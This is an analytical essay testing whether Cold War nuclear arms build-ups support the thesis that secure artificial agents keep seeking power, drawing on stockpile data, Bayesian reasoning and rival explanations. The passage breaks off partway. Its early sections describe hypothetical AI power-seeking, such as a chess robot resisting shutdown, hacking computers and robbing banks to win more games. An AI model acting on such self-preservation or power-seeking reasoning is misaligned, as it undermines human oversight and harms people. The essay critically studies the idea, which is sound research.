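# How much two Cold War superpowers can tell us about power-seeking in artificial agents

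## What is the Cold War supposed to show about artificial agents?

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after a nuclear attack, so neither could conquer its rival without being ruined itself. Yet both kept adding warheads, missiles, submarines and bombers, and political scientists still disagree about why.

This history has some bearing on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Several writers on AI risk hold that capable artificial agents, meaning systems that choose actions to pursue goals, will tend to gather power whatever their goals are. If they are right, an agent that is already secure may have no reason to stop gathering power. The superpowers seem to be an example, since both kept arming when they were apparently secure. How strongly their case supports this view depends on ideas from AI safety and international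 relations.

### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as survival, resources and power, because these are useful for achieving those goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

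Omohundro's usual illustration is a chess robot, which he describes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The robot values power only because power helps it win at chess, and power would help with most other goals too.

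Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. Some things make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom also thought it quite wrong to suppose that an agent with nobody to impress would settle for a modest amount of resources. He granted that people accumulate wealth beyond their needs largely for social reasons, such as status and influence. But given mature technology, an agent can use matter and energy for almost any goal, and it can always put a surplus into backups and stronger defences. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had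 made 32, provided that it didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it.

Accumulation past security is the continued gathering of power by an agent whose survival is already assured. The accumulation hypothesis is that agents whose survival is assured usually keep gathering power as a means to their goals.

Bostrom's argument supports the accumulation hypothesis most directly for an agent that has no serious rivals and can easily get more resources. He was much less sure about agents that compete with others of similar power. He allowed that further accumulation may not be worthwhile for them, and that strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". The superpowers were competitors of roughly similar power, so their history bears on the case Bostrom left open, which makes it more interesting as evidence. It bears less on agents without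 rivals, which most of his examples concern.

### What security means for a nuclear state

A state has a secure second strike when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Mutual assured destruction exists when two rivals each have a secure second strike against the other. The nuclear revolution is the theory that a secure second strike makes a state safe enough to stop competing for arms and territory. Its best-known proponents are the American political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz.

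Waltz argued that an attacker will hold back if it believes that even a few bombs might reach its cities, so a small force is enough if it can survive an attack. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of his debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan over the spread of nuclear weapons, quotes his claim that a "minimal deterrent" "deters as well as a maximal one". Waltz added that "force comparisons are irrelevant" once neither side can be confident of disarming the other, which implies that neither superpower would have gained anything from another thousand warheads.

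Yet the superpowers built these arsenals. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, shows that Waltz attributed the plans for nuclear victory, and the arsenals that went with them, to "human error and folly", and judged states by what their leaders did when war actually threatened. His theory can then still describe what a sensible state would do, but it no longer explains why the superpowers built the arsenals.

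The reviewer in The National Interest doubted that deterrence was ever as absolute as Waltz supposed. When two states both fear escalation, each can exploit the other's fear, and a crisis becomes a contest over who will run the greater risk. The American government accepted a showdown over Cuba in 1962 even though its officials knew it could lead to general war. So a secure second strike might protect a state from conquest but still leave it with much to lose in a dispute over Cuba or Berlin. But the reviewer agreed with Waltz that the military balance matters little when neither side can destroy the other's forces, so his argument explains tough behaviour in a crisis better than it explains thousands of extra warheads.

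This quarrel reflects a larger one within structural realism, the school that explains the conduct of states by their situation rather than by human nature or ideology. That situation is anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority above states protects them. Defensive realists, such as Waltz, think a state wants enough power to be safe, and that seeking more provokes other states to unite against it. Offensive realists think the strongest state is the safest, so a state is better off gaining as much power as it can. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes defensive realists as satisficers, who stop at "enough", and offensive realists as maximizers.

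John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, the leading offensive realist, has not softened his view. In a 2026 article on great-power competition since 1800, he describes the search for security as a competition that "never goes away". *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, in India's World, summarises the article.

### The inference, step by step

With these terms in hand, the argument from the superpowers to artificial agents can run as follows.

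1. The superpowers were secure. Each had a secure second strike, so neither needed more weapons in order to survive. To test this, one has to ask what each state had built by a given date, and whether it was in fact secure when it built the rest.
2. They went on accumulating. The stockpile record bears on this as well.
3. They did so because power serves most goals. Arsenals can have other causes, and this claim is only as good as its advantage over the rival explanations.
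4. Artificial agents share the feature that made this so. Here the question is whether such agents are enough like states for the case to carry over.

The argument also relies on a generalisation that is not in the list, from why two states built weapons to what secure agents usually do. It is unclear how much two cases can show, particularly when they were each other's rivals. It also matters whether people chose the superpowers because they fit the argument, and whether the surviving evidence is skewed because a nuclear war might have left nobody alive to study it.

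The power-seeking theorems provide a separate line of support. They are mathematical results about what the best course of action looks like for most goals in a given class. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. The theorems do not depend on the Cold War, so the two kinds of evidence need separate assessment before anyone combines them.

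Offensive realism predicts the build-up, but it gives this inference less support than it seems to, because it attributes the build-up to insecurity. Mearsheimer's states keep gathering power because they can never be sure of surviving. Craig points out that Mearsheimer must reject the logic of mutual assured destruction to keep his theory relevant, since a state that has found easy security has no need to maximise anything. Accepting Mearsheimer's explanation of the arsenals therefore means denying that the superpowers were secure. If they were secure, the build-up needs another explanation, and the accumulation hypothesis offers the general usefulness of power. The same arsenals cannot support both accounts, because the two disagree about whether the superpowers were secure.

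### Who brings states into the argument about AI

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, applies realism to artificial agents most fully. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, begins by warning that the usefulness of power is close to a tautology. If power means the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, it helps with most goals. But seeking power doesn't always pay. A household robot sent out for milk would do better to fetch the milk than to become rich first, and an agent that reaches for too much power may prompt others to combine against it.

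Hendrycks then considers the agent's surroundings. He explains that structural realists make two main assumptions in predicting that states will seek power, namely that states have no higher authority to call on and that they put survival before everything else. The three lesser assumptions are that states can harm one another, that they are rational and care about the future, and that they cannot be certain of one another's intentions. A state's values and type of government matter little to the theory. Because realists can treat the state as a black box, the theory can be applied to other kinds of agents.

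In a section called "Structural Pressures Toward Power-Seeking AI", Hendrycks asks whether AI systems could meet the same five conditions. Survival is the easiest, since an agent that ceases to exist cannot pursue its goals, and since agents that preserve themselves will tend to outlast those that do not. For the lack of a protector he gives four kinds of example:

- systems outside the control of any company or government, which would not necessarily have rights
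- systems involved in crime, which could not safely go to the authorities
- systems caught up in a war, a lethal pandemic or the destruction of the company that runs them
- systems that advise political leaders or help to run armed forces, and so take on the concerns of the state they serve

AI systems can meet the remaining conditions: hackers can destroy them, developers often give them long-term goals and design them to be rational, and one agent may be unable to tell what another intends. Hendrycks concludes that when all five conditions hold, AI systems would be in a similar position to nations that seek power for their own security. He adds that the conditions may not always hold and that people could change them, for instance through research that lets AI systems verify one another's intentions.

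Mearsheimer (2011), in *Sister Camilla and the Anarchic Schoolyard*, applies the theory to the playground of his Catholic school in New York in the early 1950s. When the fearsome Sister Camilla supervised recess, the bullies behaved. When she stayed indoors, nobody restrained them, and Mearsheimer dreamed of being as formidable as the boxer Floyd Patterson. He had little desire to hit people, but he wanted to be the strongest boy in the yard because that seemed the best way to get through recess unharmed. If the logic applies to seven-year-olds, it doesn't require territory, armies or a population, so it would seem to apply to an artificial agent in the right surroundings too. But an anecdote doesn't test the theory, and Mearsheimer only daydreamed about strength, which is much easier than acquiring it.

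Others have at least borrowed the vocabulary of structural realism. *AI Neorealism*, a forum post about how AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, takes its title from neorealism, another name for the theory.

None of these writers bases the claim about AI on the superpowers alone. Omohundro and Bostrom argue from what would help an agent reach its goals. Hendrycks gives real examples of agents that seek power as a means: software agents that learned to use barriers in a game of hide-and-seek, people who want money, companies with monopolies, and nations that bully their neighbours. He does not mention the nuclear arsenals in his account of structural realism or when he applies it to AI. The four-step inference is therefore a reconstruction of how the superpower case would have to work, and none of these writers defends it.

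The Cold War case would still add something to Hendrycks's structural argument, which gives an insecure agent a reason to gather power but leaves open what the agent does once it is safe. A defensive realist would expect it to seek less power. If the two superpowers kept gathering power once they were safe, and did so because power is useful, then making artificial agents secure might not be enough to stop them from gathering it.

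### How far a case should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio.

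Suppose, for illustration, that a state with a secure second strike continues its build-up with probability 0.8 if the accumulation hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for one such case is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 worlds in which the hypothesis is true and 100 in which it is false, each with one secure state. On the assumed figures, the state keeps building in 80 of the worlds where it is true and 20 of the worlds where it is false. An observer who sees a build-up is therefore in one of these 80 + 20 = 100 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 80 of them.

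The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who gave the hypothesis only a 10% chance would start at odds of 1 to 9 and, on the same assumed figures, end at 4 to 9, or about 31%.

Much depends on the 0.2, which is the probability that a secure state would keep building weapons for reasons other than the general usefulness of power. If that probability were 0.8, the ratio would be 1 and the arsenals would be no evidence either way. The 80% is a degree of belief in a hypothesis about agents in general, and it applies to artificial agents only if observing a state is a fair way to learn about them.

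## What did the superpowers build, and were they secure when they built it?

The inference from the superpowers to artificial agents starts from the claims that each state had a secure second strike and that each kept arming afterwards. To check these claims, we need to know what each state had built by a given year and when it became secure. Records of the arsenals are good for the American side and fair for the Soviet side. Scholars still dispute when the two states became secure and whether they stayed so.

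### Warheads, decade by decade

The American figures are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), which lists the stockpile at the end of each fiscal year from 1962 to 2023. Moscow never published a comparable series, so the Soviet figures are estimates by outside analysts. Most come from the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists written by analysts who work with the Federation of American Scientists.

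Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* lists the size of both arsenals at ten-year intervals, and its American figures from 1965 on match the official ones. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives estimates for 2026.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
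| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

These numbers cover warheads held by the military and exclude retired ones awaiting dismantlement. World totals usually include retired warheads, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) explains, so the national figures don't add up to them. The world total peaked in 1986, when Kristensen and colleagues estimate it was about 70,300.

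The two stockpiles peaked almost twenty years apart. The American one peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal 1967. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the Soviet peak at more than 40,700, in 1986. By then the American stockpile had shrunk by a quarter, while the Soviet one was more than six times its 1965 size. Both states were therefore building up their stockpiles until 1967. After that the Soviet total kept climbing while the American one fell unevenly, with a temporary rise from 25,830 in 1971 to 28,537 in 1974.

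The American build-up was also fast and early. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the peak rate at about 5,000 weapons a year and the American lead over the Soviet Union at six to ten years. By 1962 the United States had 25,540 warheads, 82% of its eventual peak. The Soviet Union had 3,322 that year, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

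A state's stockpile understates how many weapons it has built, because it excludes those the state no longer has. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the United States had produced more than 66,500 warheads since 1945, over twice its largest stockpile, and had dismantled almost 59,000 of them. They estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia produced about 55,000. The United States kept making new warheads long after 1967, but mostly to replace older ones.

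### Fewer megatons, better aim

The total explosive yield of the American arsenal began to fall before the number of warheads did. The National Academy of Sciences reports that it fell steadily from the mid-1960s. The average weapon once had a yield above one megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT, but by 1997 the average was just above 0.2 megatons. The Soviet arsenal's total yield was considerably higher than the American total late in the Cold War.

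A smaller warhead can still be the more dangerous one to a missile in its silo. A standard index of a warhead's power against hardened targets is

K = Y^(2/3) / C²

where Y is the yield and C is the typical miss distance, the radius within which half of the warheads land. Halving the miss distance multiplies K by four. To get the same gain from yield alone, a designer would need a warhead eight times as powerful, since 8^(2/3) = 4. Cutting the yield to a fifth, as in the American averages, divides K by about 2.9, and a miss distance 42% shorter makes up the loss. A state that is improving its aim can thus give up most of its megatons and still threaten more of its rival's missiles. American accuracy improved by far more than 42%.

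From 1981 to 1989, the number of American weapons ready to fire rose while the total stockpile fell from 23,208 to 22,217. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that about 7,250 American strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to strike the Soviet homeland, were on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981. Much of the increase came from 1,600 cruise missiles on B-52 bombers.

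The result is similar for Soviet strategic warheads. By the Pentagon's published count, which Norris and Cochran consider too low for both sides, the Soviet force grew from 5,000 warheads at the start of 1979 to 7,000 at the start of 1981. The American force fell from 9,200 to 9,000 over the same period.

Spending is the least useful measure for comparing the superpowers, because the Soviet government released almost nothing about its own forces. In broad terms, American spending on strategic forces was highest around 1960, fell during the 1970s and rose again in the 1980s, when both the stockpile and its yield were well below their peaks.

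Which of these measures matters depends on what we mean by power. The United States stopped adding to its ability to devastate a country in the 1960s, when it had far more than it needed, but it kept adding to its ability to destroy the other side's forces, known as counterforce, until the end of the Cold War and afterwards. Counterforce is probably the better measure here, because neither state gained much from being able to destroy the same city several times over. But a state that seeks counterforce may be trying to protect itself, so this measure also makes the motive harder to infer.

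### What they agreed to give up

The superpowers also accepted limits on their arsenals, which complicates their use as an example of endless accumulation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and a protocol soon reduced this to one. Each government thereby left most of its cities open to retaliation, which makes more sense for a state that accepts mutual assured destruction than for one that wants every advantage it can get.

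The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were a weaker restraint. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and by then one missile could carry several warheads, each with its own target. Norris and Cochran note that Soviet strategic forces increased significantly when the Soviet Union fitted its missiles with such warheads. A second agreement, signed in 1979, never came into force.

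The United States may have used SALT to compete rather than to restrain itself. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviews four books critical of the theory of the nuclear revolution, including *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) by the political scientist Brendan Green. Drawing on declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, Green found that American negotiators consistently tried to limit the numbers in which the Soviet Union led and protect the technology in which the United States led. The three presidents also used the talks to fend off domestic pressure for a slower competition. On this evidence, a state can sign a treaty as a way to compete, so signing doesn't show that it is satisfied with what it has.

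Later agreements went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required cuts in long-range forces. But Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required the destruction of warheads, nor covered short-range weapons or those in storage.

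Some of the deepest cuts happened without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw most of his country's short-range nuclear weapons. In the following fiscal year the American stockpile fell from 19,008 to 13,708, the largest yearly drop in the official series, and the number of American short-range weapons has since declined by more than 90%. Russia's cuts are harder to verify. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Nuclear Overview*, a Russian ambassador announced in 2004 that his country had "practically completed" its part, except for the army's weapons. Later that year, after American officials expressed doubts, another Russian official described the pledge as a gesture of goodwill that did not bind Russia.

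The cuts of the 1990s are some evidence against the accumulation hypothesis. Between 1990 and 2000 the United States cut its stockpile from 21,392 warheads to 10,577, when it had no rival of its own size. If warheads were useful for almost any goal, a state in that position would have had good reason to keep them. Perhaps American leaders had decided that most of them were useless, or cost more than they were worth. Either way, they judged that they had enough of this kind of power. But they kept improving other kinds, and Avey writes that advances in nuclear and non-nuclear weapons have vastly improved American counterforce in the past thirty years.

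The timing also suggests that the rivalry mattered more than the level of security. Both states made cuts on this scale when the political conflict was ending, rather than when they first obtained a secure second strike.

The last limits on the two arsenals expired in February 2026 with New START, the 2010 treaty that allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials then said they would keep to its central limits as long as the United States did. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that at the start of 2026 Russia had 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and the United States 1,670. Both figures exceed the 1,550 limit because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently.

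Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including retired ones. Russia has about 5,420 of these and the United States about 5,042, together some 86% of the total. Military stockpiles hold 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year before. The number available for use is therefore rising again, although China and several smaller nuclear powers account for much of the growth. Russia is mainly modernising its arsenal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes this partly to a strong desire for parity with the United States and for prestige, and also to the weakness of Russia's conventional forces.

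### When each side became safe

The United States was the first to have a secure second-strike capability. Its bombers and early missiles might have been vulnerable to a surprise attack, but in November 1960 the submarine George Washington left on the first patrol with Polaris missiles, and the Soviet navy had little hope of finding submarines like it. Most accounts date the Soviet equivalent to the second half of the 1960s or the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union had large numbers of missiles in hardened silos and a modern fleet of missile submarines.

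On these dates, mutual assured destruction began when the American stockpile was near or past its peak, so most American warheads were built too early to be examples of building under it. The Soviet stockpile looks like a better example, because it more than doubled between 1975 and 1986, when by the usual dating the country was already safe.

It is less clear how safe Soviet forces were, because few of their missile submarines were at sea. Norris and Cochran report that the United States kept 60 to 65% of its missile submarines at sea at any time, while the Soviet Union kept only about 15 to 20%. When the Soviet fleet numbered around 60, American forces had only nine to twelve submarines at sea to find. Others had missiles that could reach the United States from port, but they were much easier targets there. Soviet bombers were not kept on alert.

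The Soviet Union, which multiplied its warheads after 1967, was thus the less secure superpower. Its build-up is therefore weaker evidence than it appears from the totals that states keep accumulating weapons after they are secure.

### Can a state lose its second strike?

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), another of the four books Avey reviews, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press say they think scholars have exaggerated how easily a state becomes safe. They argue that states struggle to reach "stalemate", in which neither side can win a nuclear war, and may not be able to keep it.

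Lieber and Press argue that a state is safe only if its arsenal "cannot be destroyed in any conceivable disarming strike". A small arsenal does not meet this standard. It deters attack in peacetime, because no government wants to risk even a few nuclear explosions, but once a war has begun, the enemy has a strong motive to destroy it before anyone can use it. They argue that the Soviet Union's few weapons in the 1950s made an American attack less likely but greatly increased the damage the country would have suffered in a war. If they are right, Waltz's minimal deterrent would have been a poor choice, and Soviet leaders had a sound reason to build many more weapons.

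Lieber and Press also claim that technology can undo a stalemate. Better accuracy and sensors make it easier to find and destroy weapons that used to be safe, and faster data processing helps an attacker track moving targets. They support this with a study of nuclear postures and with detailed technical models. The models can show that an attack might work but not what leaders at the time believed, which matters at least as much for the accumulation hypothesis.

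Green gives more direct evidence of those beliefs, because he uses what American officials wrote at the time. He argues that the survivability of nuclear weapons varied over time, between types of weapon and between the two superpowers. Missiles and submarines also depend on orders from above. An attack on the headquarters and communications that carry those orders might delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to destroy the forces themselves. Defences might then cope with a partial and disorganised response.

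In work with Austin Long, Green also argues that American intelligence learned to track Soviet missile submarines and target mobile missiles, with more success than most scholars had assumed. These forces were supposed to guarantee Soviet retaliation, so if Long and Green are right, Soviet leaders had good reason to be afraid. Avey, looking at American policy as a whole, similarly concludes that the United States planned massive strikes on vulnerable Soviet forces early in the Cold War, and in its last decades consistently tried to overcome the Soviet deterrent.

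Avey notes that Green, Lieber and Press say a disarming strike might have become possible if the political stakes were high enough, not that it would have been easy or appealing. None of this is a claim that the United States could have won a nuclear war with bearable losses.

### The case for the nuclear revolution

Defenders of the nuclear revolution can accept much of this history and still deny that it changed anything important. They think stalemate is durable because, as Waltz argued, a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. Even if the American navy could have found most Soviet submarines, it would have missed some. Avey cites Christopher Clary's point that mobile forces remain hard to locate in most nuclear rivalries, even with current technology.

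They also respond to the worry that a secure second strike leaves room for smaller wars. Jervis argued that even limited fighting between nuclear powers is dangerous because it can escalate when nobody wants it to. A false alarm, an unauthorised launch or a misunderstanding could turn a local battle into a general war. Leaders who know this should be cautious whatever the exact balance of forces. Nuclear powers have not fought a major war with each other, which fits this account, and all the critics reviewed here concede that nuclear weapons have helped to prevent one.

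That concession leaves the build-up unexplained. Green calls the nuclear competition in the second half of the Cold War "a massive anomaly" for the theory. The theory's defenders have usually replied that bureaucratic politics or mistaken thinking produced the arsenals, but the critics reject this explanation.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating "secure" as one condition, when a force can be secure enough to deter an attacker but not to reassure its owner. Suppose that ten Soviet submarines are at sea, and that the American navy has a 90% chance of sinking each one before it can fire, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An American president considering an attack therefore faces a 65% chance that at least one submarine survives to destroy American cities, and will probably hold back. A Soviet planner faces a 35% chance of losing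 all ten, and will probably ask for more submarines.

In this example the attack never comes, as defenders of the nuclear revolution would expect, and the build-up continues, as its critics would expect. Two things would change the numbers. More than 80% of Soviet land-based missiles were on alert and could be fired within minutes, which would make the president even more cautious. The submarines might also share a fault, such as noisy engines, so that an enemy who could find one could find them all. The chance of losing all ten would then be higher than 35%, and the planner would have more reason to worry.

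Avey ends up between the two camps. He finds the critics' explanations of the competition compelling and agrees that nuclear weapons did not end power politics. But he thinks the critics' evidence strengthens the case for caution. States that compete for an advantage make their forces readier to fire, which raises the danger of an unintended war, and fear of such a war holds leaders back in a crisis. He also finds that the pressure to compete varies widely among nuclear states.

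### What remains of the security premise

If Soviet or American leaders had good reason to think they could lose their second-strike capability, their build-up shows states seeking security and is little evidence of what a state does once it is secure. The accumulation hypothesis would gain little support even if the leaders were wrong and their forces were safe all along, because a government that mistakenly feels threatened is still arming out of fear. The hypothesis requires a case in which a state knew it was secure and built more anyway.

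Doubt about whether a state was secure can greatly weaken the evidence from its build-up. The earlier illustration assumed that a secure state keeps building with probability 0.8 if the accumulation hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gave a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is only an even chance that the state was secure, and that an insecure state keeps building with probability 0.9 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of a build-up is then (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 if the hypothesis is true and (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Someone who began at even odds would move to 61% instead of 80%.

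The even chance is too low for the United States and may be too high for the Soviet Union. Avey describes the American homeland as more secure against conventional attack than any other nuclear state's, and observes that whenever one side's forces became vulnerable, the United States seemed to have the advantage. The United States also had many more submarines at sea than the Soviet Union did. If either superpower kept accumulating power after it was secure, it was probably the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was improving its counterforce capability while its total stockpile shrank.

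Some of the motives the critics give for this conduct go beyond survival. Mark Bell, in another of the reviewed books, argues that nuclear weapons give states more freedom to pursue whatever goals they have. Green thinks that a lead in nuclear competition can reassure allies and force a rival to divert its resources. Francis Gavin, whose essays make up the fourth book, adds that a large American arsenal may discourage other countries from building their own. These are uses of power as a means to many ends, as the accumulation hypothesis predicts. But these motives are hard to separate from fear, because Green also says that a lead strengthens deterrence, and a state that wants stronger deterrence may not feel secure.

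## What else could explain the same arsenals?

A government could have kept building weapons for reasons that have little to do with the general usefulness of power. Even if it felt safe, its air force might have wanted more bombers, or a senator might have wanted to keep a factory open. Its intelligence service might also have overcounted the enemy's missiles. If causes like these can produce a large arsenal by themselves, the arsenals are weaker evidence for the accumulation hypothesis, because the same warheads could exist even if the hypothesis is false.

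*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sets out three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a foreign threat. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves laboratories, armed services or politicians, whether or not it serves the country. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of what a modern state ought to have.

Sagan asks why states acquire the bomb at all, and reports that realists give domestic politics only a marginal role. They accept that bureaucratic battles may settle whether a state builds 500 or 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but think it will arm in any case once a rival has the bomb. This is a small concession on Sagan's question, but it matters much more when the dispute is about why the superpowers built the second 500, beyond what security required.

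Sagan also criticises scholars' common habit of starting from a decision to build and working backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. It is easy to make the same mistake with the accumulation hypothesis, because power is useful for almost everything, so anyone can think of a use for a warhead after a state has built it. Testing each rival explanation therefore requires an observation that would differ if the state had been seeking power as a means to its goals.

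### Target lists and rival services

In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American long-range bombers, both listed the targets for a nuclear war and worked out how many weapons it would need to destroy them. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg, 1983) traces this planning from 1945 to 1960. By Rosenberg's account, SAC grew because intelligence officers kept finding more targets, and the longer target lists required more weapons.

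The National Security Archive (2015) published one of these studies, which SAC produced in June 1956 to estimate its needs for 1959. It is about 800 pages long, and Motherboard's *The US Declassifies Its 1959 List of Cold War Nuke Targets* counts 1,100 airfields and 1,200 population centres in it. SAC's planners listed military, industrial, transport, power and communications sites within each city. Censors removed the number of weapons for each target.

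A requirement of this kind is sensitive to the planners' own rules. Suppose each weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target and there are 2,300 targets. Planners need two weapons per target to be at least 90% sure of destroying each one (1 − 0.3² = 0.91), or 4,600 in all. They need three per target to be at least 95% sure (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), or 6,900 in all. The stricter standard adds 2,300 weapons even if nothing changes in the Soviet Union.

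The way planners measured damage could have a similar effect. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects documents on the fires that nuclear explosions cause. American planners usually calculated damage from blast but not from fire, which can extend further. They therefore underestimated what each weapon would do, which raised the number they seemed to need.

Rivalry between the services added to the pressure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy had lost much of its strategic role and its share of the budget to the Air Force. In 1959 the Navy argued that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that 45 of its own Polaris submarines would come close to providing it. The proposal appealed to officials who wanted to save money, but others thought it too risky.

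In 1960 the government set up a joint staff to choose targets for both services. Its director was General Thomas Power, who also commanded SAC. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the staff's first war plan as essentially a massive nuclear strike. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, inspected the work that November and reported that the plan called for far more destruction than necessary. It still took effect in 1961.

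In the 1950s the armed services largely set the number of these weapons, and the president's adviser thought it excessive. This fits the organisational explanation better. If the United States had wanted the weapons as a means to national goals, we would expect its political leaders to have decided how many they needed and the services to have supplied them.

The interests of the military services explain the cruise missile less well. In the early 1970s the Air Force had little enthusiasm for a long-range cruise missile, which might weaken the case for its new B-1 bomber. Despite this reluctance, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, pressed the Pentagon to keep developing such missiles, partly for what they could obtain as a bargaining counter in the SALT talks. By the end of the 1980s, B-52s carried them in large numbers.

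### Factories, ministries and voters

In the early 1970s, the American political scientist James Kurth proposed an industrial explanation that he called the follow-on imperative. A large contractor has a production line and a skilled workforce that it can't leave idle. When one contract is about to end, the government tends to give the firm another for a similar product. Lockheed, for example, built the Polaris missile, then its successors Poseidon and Trident.

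This sequence fits both explanations, because each missile was also better than the last, and a government that wanted more power might have bought all three from an experienced supplier. The timing of the orders would be better evidence. If Kurth is right, a new contract should arrive when a factory is running out of work, even if the existing weapon is good enough, whereas a government that seeks power as a means should order when it sees a use for the weapon, whatever the state of the factory.

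The Soviet Union had powerful defence ministries and design bureaux, though no private contractors or contested elections. In the late 1960s two bureaux, under Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, fought to build the next generation of ICBMs, and ministers and marshals took sides. The leadership ended the quarrel by approving missiles from both. These carried several warheads each and helped the Soviet arsenal grow in the 1970s. Approving both may have been a sensible precaution in case one design failed, but it also spared the leadership from disappointing either bureau's powerful backers.

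Sagan's best evidence for electoral politics as a motive comes from India, which tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Support for the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had fallen to its lowest level after a recession and riots, and her government was breaking a railway strike. She decided on the test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. She reportedly told the defence minister only ten days before the test and the foreign minister 48 hours before, and did not ask the armed services how the weapon would affect their war plans. In a poll the next month, 90% of those who had heard of the test said they were proud of it, and Gandhi's support rose by a third.

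Sagan doesn't claim that this proves his explanation, since Gandhi never explained her decision. Farago (2025) replies in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that security concerns shape both domestic politics and norms. If so, politicians and laboratories may be channels through which fear produces weapons, rather than separate causes. That would support the security model but not the accumulation hypothesis.

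### Counting missiles that did not exist

Twice in the 1950s, Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. During the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers within a few years, and Congress added more than $900 million to the Air Force's budget. The Soviet Union built far fewer bombers than predicted. Fears of a "missile gap" followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25.

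If misperception was driving the build-up, the build-up should have slowed when the error came to light. Instead, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, and its stockpile kept growing until 1967. Misperception therefore explains the start of the missile programme better than its final size, though some of the later growth came from decisions the government had already made, because weapons take years to build.

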